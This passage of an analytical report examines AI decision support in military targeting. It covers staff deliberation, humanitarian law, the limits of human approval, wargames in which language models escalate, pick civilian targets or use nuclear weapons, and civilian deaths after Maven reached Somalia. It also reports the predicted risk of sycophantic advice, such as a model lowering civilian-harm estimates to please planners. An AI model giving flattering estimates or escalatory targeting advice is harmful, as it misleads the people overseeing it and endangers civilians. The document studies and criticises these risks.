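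The command keeps forces ready, manages an alliance, carries out policy and conducts diplomacy, under several authorities. The models produced several descriptions of its roles, missions and functions. Each was tidy and defensible but failed in a different place, usually by making one role subordinate to another. Because a new draft took almost no effort, the planners could generate several and work out why each failed. They concluded that no single description would fit, and recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions.

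This account supports both sides of the argument about AI and deliberation. The drafts' orderly structure obscured a real conflict, and a staff that had asked for only one draft might have briefed it to the commander. But being able to produce several drafts with little effort helped the planners find the conflict. Denzel had no comparison group, so he cannot show that the staff would have missed it without AI, and people in such a headquarters may well have suspected it already. He is also a graduate of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, and a less experienced team might not have questioned the drafts as closely.

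Comparing drafts shows only where they differ. If five drafts all assume that a port will stay open, reading them side by side will not reveal the assumption. Drafts from a single model are especially likely to share assumptions.

### How AI output can narrow a discussion

The first proposal a staff sees can determine what it discusses. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a scene in which aircraft have only minutes of fuel left and an AI highlights one of the many buildings on a screen, after which the range of choices collapses. People who begin by asking how to strike that building may never ask whether to strike another, or to wait. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured a related effect in individuals called anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it. Talbert's scene illustrates how something similar could happen to a targeting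 team, but it is not a measurement. A colleague's proposal can anchor a discussion too, although the others usually know what that colleague tends to overlook.

Ranking can hide options even when the software has generated them. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) criticises COA-GPT's scoring on these grounds. The software adds ten points for each friendly unit that crosses the river and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts ten for each friendly unit lost. Suppose four friendly units cross under either of two plans. The first plan attacks head-on, destroys six enemy units and loses two, for a score of 80. The second goes around the enemy, destroys two units and loses none, for a score of 60. A commander who needs those friendly units next week may prefer the second plan, but it will be lower on the list, perhaps too low for a busy staff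 to reach.

Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares COA-GPT's score to the body count that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and the count was a poor guide to whether the enemy would go on fighting. Only 2 per cent of American commanders considered it an effective measure, according to a study he cites. He fears that an exact-looking score will give commanders an illusion of objectivity and lead them to underestimate whatever it leaves out. COA-GPT's formula plainly has omissions, but Gallitelli did not test whether they change what a staff chooses. The comparison is also a little unfair, since COA-GPT's developers could add terms for civilians or for preserving the force, though morale and political consequences would be much harder to add.

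A well-written plan can make it hard to notice that nobody has made a necessary choice. Suppose a plan has sections on protecting shipping, reassuring an ally and keeping bombers ready, and all three depend on the same tankers. Each section may be sound, but the plan does not work until someone decides which of them loses its tankers first. Denzel argues that language models are good at writing balanced plans like this, which look complete because they give every objective similar weight. He writes that he has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision, but he does not say how often. The weak results on decision points in MA-Bench fit his argument, but the benchmark did not test whether staff officers who read such briefs also overlook decision points.

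A fast tempo can also cut discussion short. An essay on oversight in War on the Rocks argues that existing review processes were not built for a thousand strikes a day. Ten teams sharing that load would have about 14 minutes per strike, which leaves an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander little time to disagree. The number of strikes is reported, but the effect on discussion is a reasonable inference. Confirming it would require a record of how long teams talked and what they left out.

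Finally, responsibility can be spread across so many people that nobody feels responsible. An analyst approves a detection, a weaponeer approves the choice of bomb, a lawyer relies on the estimate of civilian harm, and a commander signs a file that three people have already approved. Each may assume that someone else has checked who is in the building. Denzel expects orderly AI plans to make this worse, because people tend to agree with them and the outcome is tied to a process instead of to anyone's decision. This is also an argument from experience. Long chains of approval existed before AI. In the telephone call before the strike beside the Euphrates, it was clear whose answer counted, and a force can counter the problem by giving each question to one named person.

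### How AI could improve a discussion

Staffs also deliberate imperfectly without AI. *Beyond Linear Planning* argues that planners who rely on human thinking alone often oversimplify complex situations to make them clear. The participants in DASH-3, who forgot much of what they had read, fit that description. The paper proposes mixed planning groups of people and AI.

Despite his criticism, Gallitelli sees large advantages in AI planning. He estimates that a commander and staff can typically evaluate two or three courses of action, while a system like COA-GPT can generate dozens that differ in manoeuvre and risk, so a plan that goes around the enemy might at least appear on the list. But a staff with time to study only three still needs the software to help choose which three, so the problem of ranking remains.

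If AI shortens drafting, a staff could have more time for judgment. Suppose a staff has six hours and normally spends four on drafting and two on discussion. If software cuts the drafting to ten minutes, the staff can discuss the plan for nearly six hours. Its commander can also bring the deadline forward and leave two hours for discussion, or one. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video message quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Decisions can be both smarter and faster if the software saves enough time, but an hour used to strike sooner is no longer available for discussion. Commanders decide how to use the saved time, so two headquarters with the same software could spend very different amounts of time deliberating.

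The War on the Rocks essay on oversight argues that safeguards need not slow a force down. It proposes using AI as a red team, a group assigned to find weaknesses in a plan before the enemy does. One system would nominate a target and another would test the nomination against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The second system could point out relevant precedents or warn that a strike would offend an ally. The essay says commanders should want this help because they risk their careers, and possibly their liberty, if they are wrong.

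An example in the essay shows where such a system could be useful. Intelligence has found an enemy commander in a compound, and a strike would be lawful. But he is in touch with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, the compound is close to an important cultural site, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. In British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Software could remind a tired staff about the talks if someone had given it that highly secret information, but a person would still have to decide whether killing the commander is worth losing the talks.

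The red team would also have to be selective. If it raised ten objections to each of a thousand nominations a day, and each objection took a minute to read, the staff would need about 167 hours a day to read them. People would soon dismiss the objections without considering them. The essay concedes that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. A second system trained on similar data would also miss many of the first one's errors. Even so, the proposal is worth testing, partly because junior officers may find it easier to support an objection already on the screen than to be the first to contradict a colonel.

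A model could also tell a staff what it wants to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of this risk. A system might, for example, give a low estimate of civilian harm because an accurate one would complicate the mission. This is a prediction about military systems, not a finding, but sycophancy would be a serious fault in a program meant to disagree.

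### What the law asks of those who plan and decide

Some of this deliberation is a legal duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions and respect proportionality.

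The article covers people who plan attacks as well as people who decide on them, so a commander's signature does not relieve the staff of these duties. The Protocol also requires the attacker, when several targets would give a similar military advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A staff that sees only the top of a ranked list may be unable to make that comparison, however carefully it reviews the first target.

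What counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including the time available. If a missile launcher is about to fire, a commander may have only a minute for checks. A force that aims to carry out a thousand strikes a day is also short of time, but by its own choice. It would be odd if a force could reduce its duty to verify targets by deciding to strike more of them.

Proportionality is the hardest duty to hand to software, because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues against autonomous weapons before an Irish parliamentary committee, describes proportionality as a subjective assessment that requires human judgment. With a decision-support system, a person still makes the comparison, but software may supply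 both the expected number of civilian deaths and the value of the target. If the software counts 5 people in a building with 20 people inside, a conscientious commander may approve an attack that he would have refused with the right number. His duty to verify therefore has to cover the figures he relies on, as far as is feasible.

It is unclear how much reliance on software is reasonable. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published Australian doctrine has not yet set a standard for a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on a recommendation written by AI.

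The American position is also unsettled. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo in January apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. But in June, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent by campaigners to the congressional armed services committees, still described that requirement as part of the department's directive.

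Even if the requirement survives, it covers weapons, not planning software. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change". According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), a Senate committee has adopted a measure intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force. Responsibility is a weaker safeguard than judgment, because a commander can be held responsible for a strike he had no time to examine.

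### Whether approval by a person is enough

How much a human reviewer can change in AI targeting depends on when the review happens. If software narrows ten thousand detections to fifty, a review before that step can change which targets a commander sees, but a later one can only remove some of the fifty. Officials often answer concerns about AI targeting by pointing out that a person approves every strike. President Trump told *Time* in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America reported. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth more precisely whether people reviewed the AI's work in the war with Iran, and at what point.

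At a September 2026 hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval might not ensure control. The witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, who works on applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a serving commander or represented a company that builds the software, so the hearing is better evidence of what outside experts worry about than of how staffs reach decisions.

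Wood and Rebera explain that a person can be "in the loop" without being able to intervene, because they may not understand the system, may see only some of its steps, may be too slow, or may defer to it. They also suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. An officer who has approved 200 routine nominations that day will have less attention left for one that would put a family in the building at risk, so a rule that sends every nomination to the same officer could weaken the review of those that need it most.

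The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that it is partly wrong to think higher stakes make a human in the loop more essential. Human oversight works best when errors are visible and people can revisit a decision. In a crisis, information is incomplete and hesitation is dangerous, so oversight corrects fewer errors. This is a good reason not to rely on a last-minute approval, but a much weaker reason to remove the person, because the software also has incomplete information in a crisis.

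Requiring a person's approval can still prevent a death. In an example from Wood and Rebera, software flags a man as a threat, but an operator watches the video and sees that he is unarmed. The operator catches the error because the video shows it and there is time to watch. With only the software's label, the operator would have almost no way to catch it.

So human approval is not always enough. Approval can amount to a judgment if the officer can see other options, obtain facts that are not in the file, delay the strike and refuse it without being punished. The targeting officer in Iraq could have refused, and he knew the history of the house well, but he could not get a better picture of the four men in the few seconds he had. He exercised judgment with very little evidence, and no AI was involved.

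Critics disagree about what should be done. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which the commission added to the hearing's record, calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain. The War on the Rocks essay raises the same concern about speed but recommends that governments redesign oversight, probably with more trust in the technology than they are comfortable with now. They differ mainly on whether a staff can deliberate properly at the pace that makes the software attractive. A force that recorded how its staffs deliberate could provide evidence on this.

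### Signs of real deliberation

The rejection rate is the easiest sign of proper review to collect. If a staff approves every nomination for a month, either the software is extraordinarily good or nobody is reviewing its nominations properly. A rate above zero is much less informative. Suppose two staffs each review 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Staff | Wrong nominations rejected | Right nominations rejected | Rejection rate |
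|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 10% |
| Guessing | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |

The two rates are identical, even though the guessing staff's rejections were no better than random. To tell the two staffs apart, a force needs to know which nominations were wrong, either by planting errors or by having a sample independently investigated.

Changes to a draft show that someone has read it, but a staff can rewrite half the sentences without changing the target, the weapon or the timing. Counting only substantive changes would help, but it would still miss the work of planners who, like Denzel's colleagues, discard several drafts before keeping one. The draft they keep might need no changes, so a log that began with it would make an unusually thorough staff look passive.

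Time spent on review is just as easy to misread. An average of five minutes per nomination could mean that every review took five minutes, or that 95 out of 100 took one minute and the other five took 81 minutes each. The second pattern might be sensible if those five were the difficult cases, or alarming if the staff spent the 81 minutes waiting for a lawyer to call back. A force would learn more from the shortest review times and a record of what the reviewer opened.

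Recorded objections are the closest measure of deliberation, but they can be hard to interpret. Their absence may mean that everyone agreed, that nobody had time to write, or that what happened to the last person who objected deterred others. A large number may mean that officers are protecting themselves in case the strike goes wrong. If software drafts the objections, the record can contain many of them even when nobody on the staff disagreed. It is more useful to know whether someone answered the objection, looked for new evidence or changed the plan. Denzel recommends that staffs present AI-generated options to the commander together with an analysis of where each one fails, which would leave a record of this kind.

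Such records also help a force learn from its mistakes. According to the War on the Rocks essay, a review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. Investigators could not do the same for a system that kept no record of how it selected a target.

All four signs become less reliable once staff know that their superiors are counting them. If a headquarters demanded a 5 per cent rejection rate, staff would produce one whether or not the targets warranted it, much as units in Vietnam supplied the body counts the Pentagon wanted. A study of targeting reported by UK Defence Journal similarly argues that goals for the number of targets in a set time risk removing human judgment from war.

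A test of what the staff has learned would be harder to fake. After a staff approves a plan in an exercise, the organisers could change one fact, such as the position of the air defence battery, switch off the software and ask for a revised plan. Evaluators could then compare staffs that had started from an AI draft with staffs that had written their own, without knowing which was which. The result could mislead if the software would normally be available in war, so the organisers should also run the test with it switched on.

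## What wargames show about AI advice and human judgment

A wargame suits such a test because organisers can put several teams through the same fictional crisis and record what each discusses and decides. Researchers have brought AI into wargames in three ways.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| People play with and without an AI aid | Whether the aid changes the options a staff considers, its arguments, its speed or its use of force | How the same people would act with real lives at stake |
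| People and AI systems play the same game separately | Whether a model's choices resemble those of experts | How the experts would respond to the model's advice |
| AI systems play one another | How models behave under a given set of instructions | Anything about people |

A wargame can test how AI advice affects human judgment only if people in the game use an AI aid. Most of the well-known results on language models come from games in which nobody receives AI advice. Those results are evidence of what a model might recommend to a strike planner, who could still reject the recommendation.

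### Staffs with and without software

The most useful game for strike planning would involve many staffs and give half of them a language model. Observers would record how many options each staff considered, how many objections its members raised, how long it took and how much force it chose. There appears to be no well-known published game of this kind with a control group, though armed forces may have run one without releasing the results. DASH-1 compared crews with and without software, but its published results cover speed and valid solutions, not discussion or dissent.

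Controlled games with older planning software come closest. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes tests of RAID, a program that predicted an enemy's moves and recommended responses. The commander used RAID in some games and had a small staff of human experts instead in the others. A human commander and four operators played the enemy. Each experiment ran for about two weeks and included 20 to 30 games of 90 to 150 minutes, according to *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016), and the experimenters assigned games to commanders at random. Random assignment makes practice a less likely explanation for any difference than in DASH-1, where every crew worked without the software first.

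The first paper's title gives its conclusion, that such predictions improve a commander's decisions. But RAID replaced the staff, so the games could compare the two but could not show how a staff behaves with the program's help. Even a commander who did better with RAID had lost the advisers who might have objected to a bad idea.

*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a blind comparison of plans made by hand with plans made using the CADET software. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, judged planning tables for five brigade attacks. Staffs of four or five officers had typically spent three to four hours on each manual table. CADET produced the others, and a retired Army officer edited them. The judges did not know that software had helped with any of the tables. This is a sound way to compare finished plans, but it gives no information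 about the arguments that produced them.

The trial at Fort Leavenworth did observe officers at work. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* suggests that such tools could make planners more inventive by helping them quickly explore unusual options. That is plausible, but the trial was too small to test it. None of these programs was a language model, and the fluent explanations language models produce may affect a staff differently.

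A proper trial with language models would need many officers. Suppose half of unaided staffs overlook a safer option, and software cuts that share to a quarter. A trial would need about 58 staffs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. At five officers per staff, that is 580 officers in total. A trial might need fewer staffs to detect differences in discussion time or the number of options, because those measures carry more information than a yes-or-no result.

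### Experts compared with language models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the president over two moves and had 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to military strikes. In the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with a single model writing the discussion for each team of six.

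GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. An action counts as a match if the difference in how often the model and the experts chose it was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams, the percentage for an action that half of them chose is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the model and the experts could still differ considerably on a matched action. One clear difference was that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the new weapon for automated targeting, though not in its fully automatic mode.

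The simulated discussions were much worse than the human ones. The simulated players made short statements and rarely responded to one another except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. The characters they assigned to the players made no significant difference either, with teams of "strict pacifists" choosing much the same actions as teams of "aggressive sociopaths".

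This is a limited warning for a staff that wants software to challenge its plans. A single model wrote all six parts, and separate models with different instructions might disagree more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also produced better discussions than GPT-3.5, and Lamparth and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models become more capable.

How aggressive the models were in the study depended on the model and on how it reached its decision. Writing out a discussion first made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive and brought them closer to the human teams, so they were evidently less aggressive than the experts when they gave their decisions directly. GPT-4o tended to exceed the human level as the discussions grew longer. The models' recommendations therefore changed with the length of an invented conversation, which has nothing to do with the situation in the Taiwan Strait. Later accounts suggest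 a simpler result. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), for example, summarises the study as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

Oddly, adding the president's priorities to the briefing also made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. The priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Perhaps GPT-3.5 gave most weight to the first. The experts always received the priorities, so we can't tell whether adding them would have affected the experts similarly.

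### Models that choose targets

A second 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, used no human players. Language models played the leaders of eight nations, and the researchers scored how far each crisis escalated. According to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, all five models would go as far as recommending nuclear weapons. The most quoted line, "We have it! Let's use it", came from a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Both 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models several times.

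*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' method to targeting. Six fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. They chose from 30 actions, including strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five "dual-use" targets such as a bridge and a power station. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models.

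He used four measures. Two are the average numbers of civilian and dual-use strikes per simulation. The other two estimate deaths, using a fixed figure for each civilian or dual-use target, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. These figures are based on three past attacks. One measure averages them across strikes, and the other uses the figure for the deadliest strike in each simulation. The last row of the table below is the first row divided by the second.

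| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation that had any | 5.2 | About 4.5 | 5.4 |

LLaMA-3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o's figure was too uncertain to distinguish it from either. The last row suggests that the gap comes from how often a simulation reached its first civilian strike. In simulations that had at least one, the total was about five for every model, though Gemini's figure rests on only five simulations. Retaliation could explain these totals, since all six nations ran on the same model and could react to one another.

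If each nation took three actions a turn, a simulation contained 252 actions, and LLaMA-3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was about 1.4 per cent of them. Choosing at random from the menu would have produced 42 civilian strikes. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, but a planning aid that proposed a strike on a refugee camp once in several hundred suggestions would still be dangerous.

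Estimated deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This increase is a reason to test planning software over a long operation as well as on single requests. The death figures are rough, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models.

He tested whether location affected the results by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region had no significant effect on civilian strikes, though Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. He did not vary the list of actions or the instructions, and he acknowledges that offering 15 strikes among 30 actions may have encouraged the models to attack. The study had no human comparison. It also measures only whether a model will select a target that is clearly civilian, whereas many real errors,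 such as the one at Minab, involve a protected building that is misidentified in the records.

### Nuclear crises between models

Payne's games used newer models than Drinkall's and gave them far more destructive options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline.

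At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 7 per cent of the models' choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in all eight of them, but in only one in six of its open-ended games. If the games were independent and deadlines made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time. It also won six of eight games with a deadline and none of four without one, but this is weaker evidence, because on the same assumptions it would happen about 6 per cent of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

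In these games, a deadline meant that the model knew which turn would be the last. The model did not have less time to work, so the result does not show what happens to an officer with 90 seconds to decide. But a staff may well give its software a similar deadline, for example by telling it that a missile launcher will escape in ten minutes. Payne argues that safety tests should include such deadlines, since a model that seems restrained without one may lose that restraint when given one.

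Axios' report on the study, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), quotes Payne saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He told Axios that he is concerned about decision support, where models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. His games could not test that influence because no human strategist took part.

### Why the models escalated

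*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the accidents that Payne built into his games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action.

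Payne reports this, but he also writes that GPT "proved willing" to reach the highest level, and the post is right to object to that. The accidents explain only part of the escalation, though, because GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions in both games, an expanded nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other.

The post also points out that actions at or above tactical nuclear strikes made up at most 11 per cent of any model's choices. The 95 per cent figure counts games, so a game with one nuclear strike in 20 turns counts as much as a game with ten strikes. By the same count, 95 per cent of the games included no deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini made that choice, in one game.

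A critique in War on the Rocks argues that calling games between models wargames is a "category error", because wargaming is a way to study how people think under strategic conditions. It accepts that such games can help researchers understand the models. That knowledge is useful for decision support, but the critique is a good reason not to treat Payne's results as a forecast of what governments would do with AI advice.

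An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the game's objectives cause the escalation, rather than any general tendency in the models. Its authors ran a few games without specified goals, in which the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They say that so few runs cannot settle the question and that they do not know which of the two changes mattered.

Payne's prompts give this explanation some support. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and models playing that leader then wrote that their reputation for unpredictability was an asset. In games between a rising and a declining power, the prompts also told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne counts the models' reasoning about closing windows of opportunity as evidence for a theory of how rising powers behave, but the models were at least partly repeating their instructions.

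Lamparth and colleagues cite a much older precedent, Emery's history of early American wargaming, which found that replacing human players with computer models led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons. Those programs were not trained on human language, so such training cannot be the only reason machines escalate in these games. According to Drinkall, Emery's explanation is that abstract games hide the moral consequences of war. This could affect human players too. The experts in the Taiwan Strait game knew that nobody would die, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what they would advise in a real crisis.

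### How wording changes the advice

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's recommendation even when the military facts stay the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the models' decisions. It also describes Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English. His rates might have been different in another language.

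A staff could check for this by asking its software the same question in several ways. If the software recommended a strike in response to four of ten versions and waiting in response to the other six, the staff would know that the wording was affecting the answer and should give the advice little weight. Ten identical answers would be more reassuring, but they could all rest on the same outdated record.

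Replacing the model can also change the advice, as the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 shows. By October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than any model in Payne's games. These models may escalate more or less readily than the older ones, and their scores on planning briefs do not show which. An armed force would have to run such games on the model it uses, with its own instructions, and repeat them after each replacement. This is practical because games between models are cheap, which is their main advantage over games with people.

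### AI on both sides of Air Force wargames

In November 2025 the US Air Force asked companies for wargaming systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and respond to events in real time. According to Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, the agents would play against one another, against people or alongside them. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs its Studies and Analysis division, described plans to use AI for both sides. He said the tools the Air Force uses to explore its own courses of action "apply equally well" to the enemy's.

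Having software play the red team could allow far more games than human players have time for, but it could also remove an independent check. Suppose software drafts 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a weakness that the software missed. A human red team that finds half of these weaknesses defeats ten of the plans. If the same software plays red and misses all the weaknesses again, the plans win all 100 games instead of 90, though they are no better. In practice, the software would probably find some of the weaknesses, because attacking a plan is a different task from writing one. Using another company's model for red might help less than expected, since models from different companies share many errors.

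Niewood recognises part of the problem. He told his audience that adversaries "may think differently than we do", and the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI. He also suggested building personas of commanders and operators to represent the fog of war. The models in Lamparth and colleagues' study could not do this, since the pacifists and sociopaths they played made the same choices. The newer models in Payne's games wrote in character, but a persona also has to change the model's decisions.

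It is also hard to check whether a persona is accurate. China has not recently fought a major regional conflict that the United States could observe, so there is little recent evidence of how its commanders would behave in one. A model asked to play a Chinese general may reproduce American assumptions about Chinese generals, and American planners may find it convincing because they share those assumptions.

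The Air Force could measure how much it loses by using software to play red if it had people play red in a random tenth of its games, against the same plans that the software faces in the rest. If people defeated many more of the plans, their winning moves would show what the software's version of the enemy was missing.

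## What strikes in Somalia and Iran show about review in wartime

Researchers cannot run a war twice, with and without the software, as they can a wargame, so evidence from combat has to come from comparing one period with another or reconstructing single strikes. Secrecy weakens both methods because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven has assisted since December 2017 remains classified.

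Much stays unknown even when the military discloses its use of AI. The US said that Maven had helped it find targets for strikes in Iraq, and later admitted that the strikes had caused a civilian casualty. This would be the first time any military has admitted civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. Maven may have labelled the car correctly. If so, any failure lay in checking who was standing nearby, and detection accuracy figures would not reveal it.

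### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase, according to Manson's book. US forces had been conducting covert raids and drone strikes there for more than a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that local sources or officials attributed to the United States. Airwars published the analysis jointly with The Intercept, whose article is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The first, second and fourth rows of the table give the analysis's counts as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the third row divides the second by the first.

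| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the higher toll per strike.

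Airwars' figures are good evidence that strikes and civilian deaths both increased, but weak evidence that the average strike became more dangerous. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk of harming civilians had been the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The numbers are also too small to rule out a modest improvement.

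The Intercept lists other changes that happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed in order to strike. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. US forces also began to rely more on private contractors.

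The new rules could explain the whole pattern even if AI played no part. A near-certainty rule blocks the riskier strikes, so dropping it should raise both the number of strikes and the average toll. A study backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism offers some support. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the study reviewed 884 air operations in those countries between 2007 and May 2025, and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm a commander may accept. The study also used Airwars' data, so it isn't independent confirmation, but about half of the years it covers came before Maven existed.

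Still, some of the increase in strikes may have been an effect of Maven rather than a separate explanation, because Maven was meant to find more targets faster. Maven and the looser rules may also have reinforced each other, since a commander needs both detected targets and rules that allow striking them. The two changes came so close together that the totals can't be used to separate their effects.

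Knowing which strikes used Maven would help a great deal, because the published totals are consistent with very different rates of harm. If Maven assisted half of the 153 strikes, that half could include all 31 of the harmful ones, a rate of about 40 per cent, or none of them.

The choice of baseline also matters. Airwars counted 67 confirmed and alleged US actions in Somalia under Presidents Bush and Obama, with at least 59 civilian deaths, according to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*. For Trump's first term, it counted 276 actions and at least 134 civilian deaths. The minimum number of civilian deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. A defender of Maven could cite that drop, but would have no better justification than a critic who cites the two-year comparison.

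### Who counts the dead in Somalia

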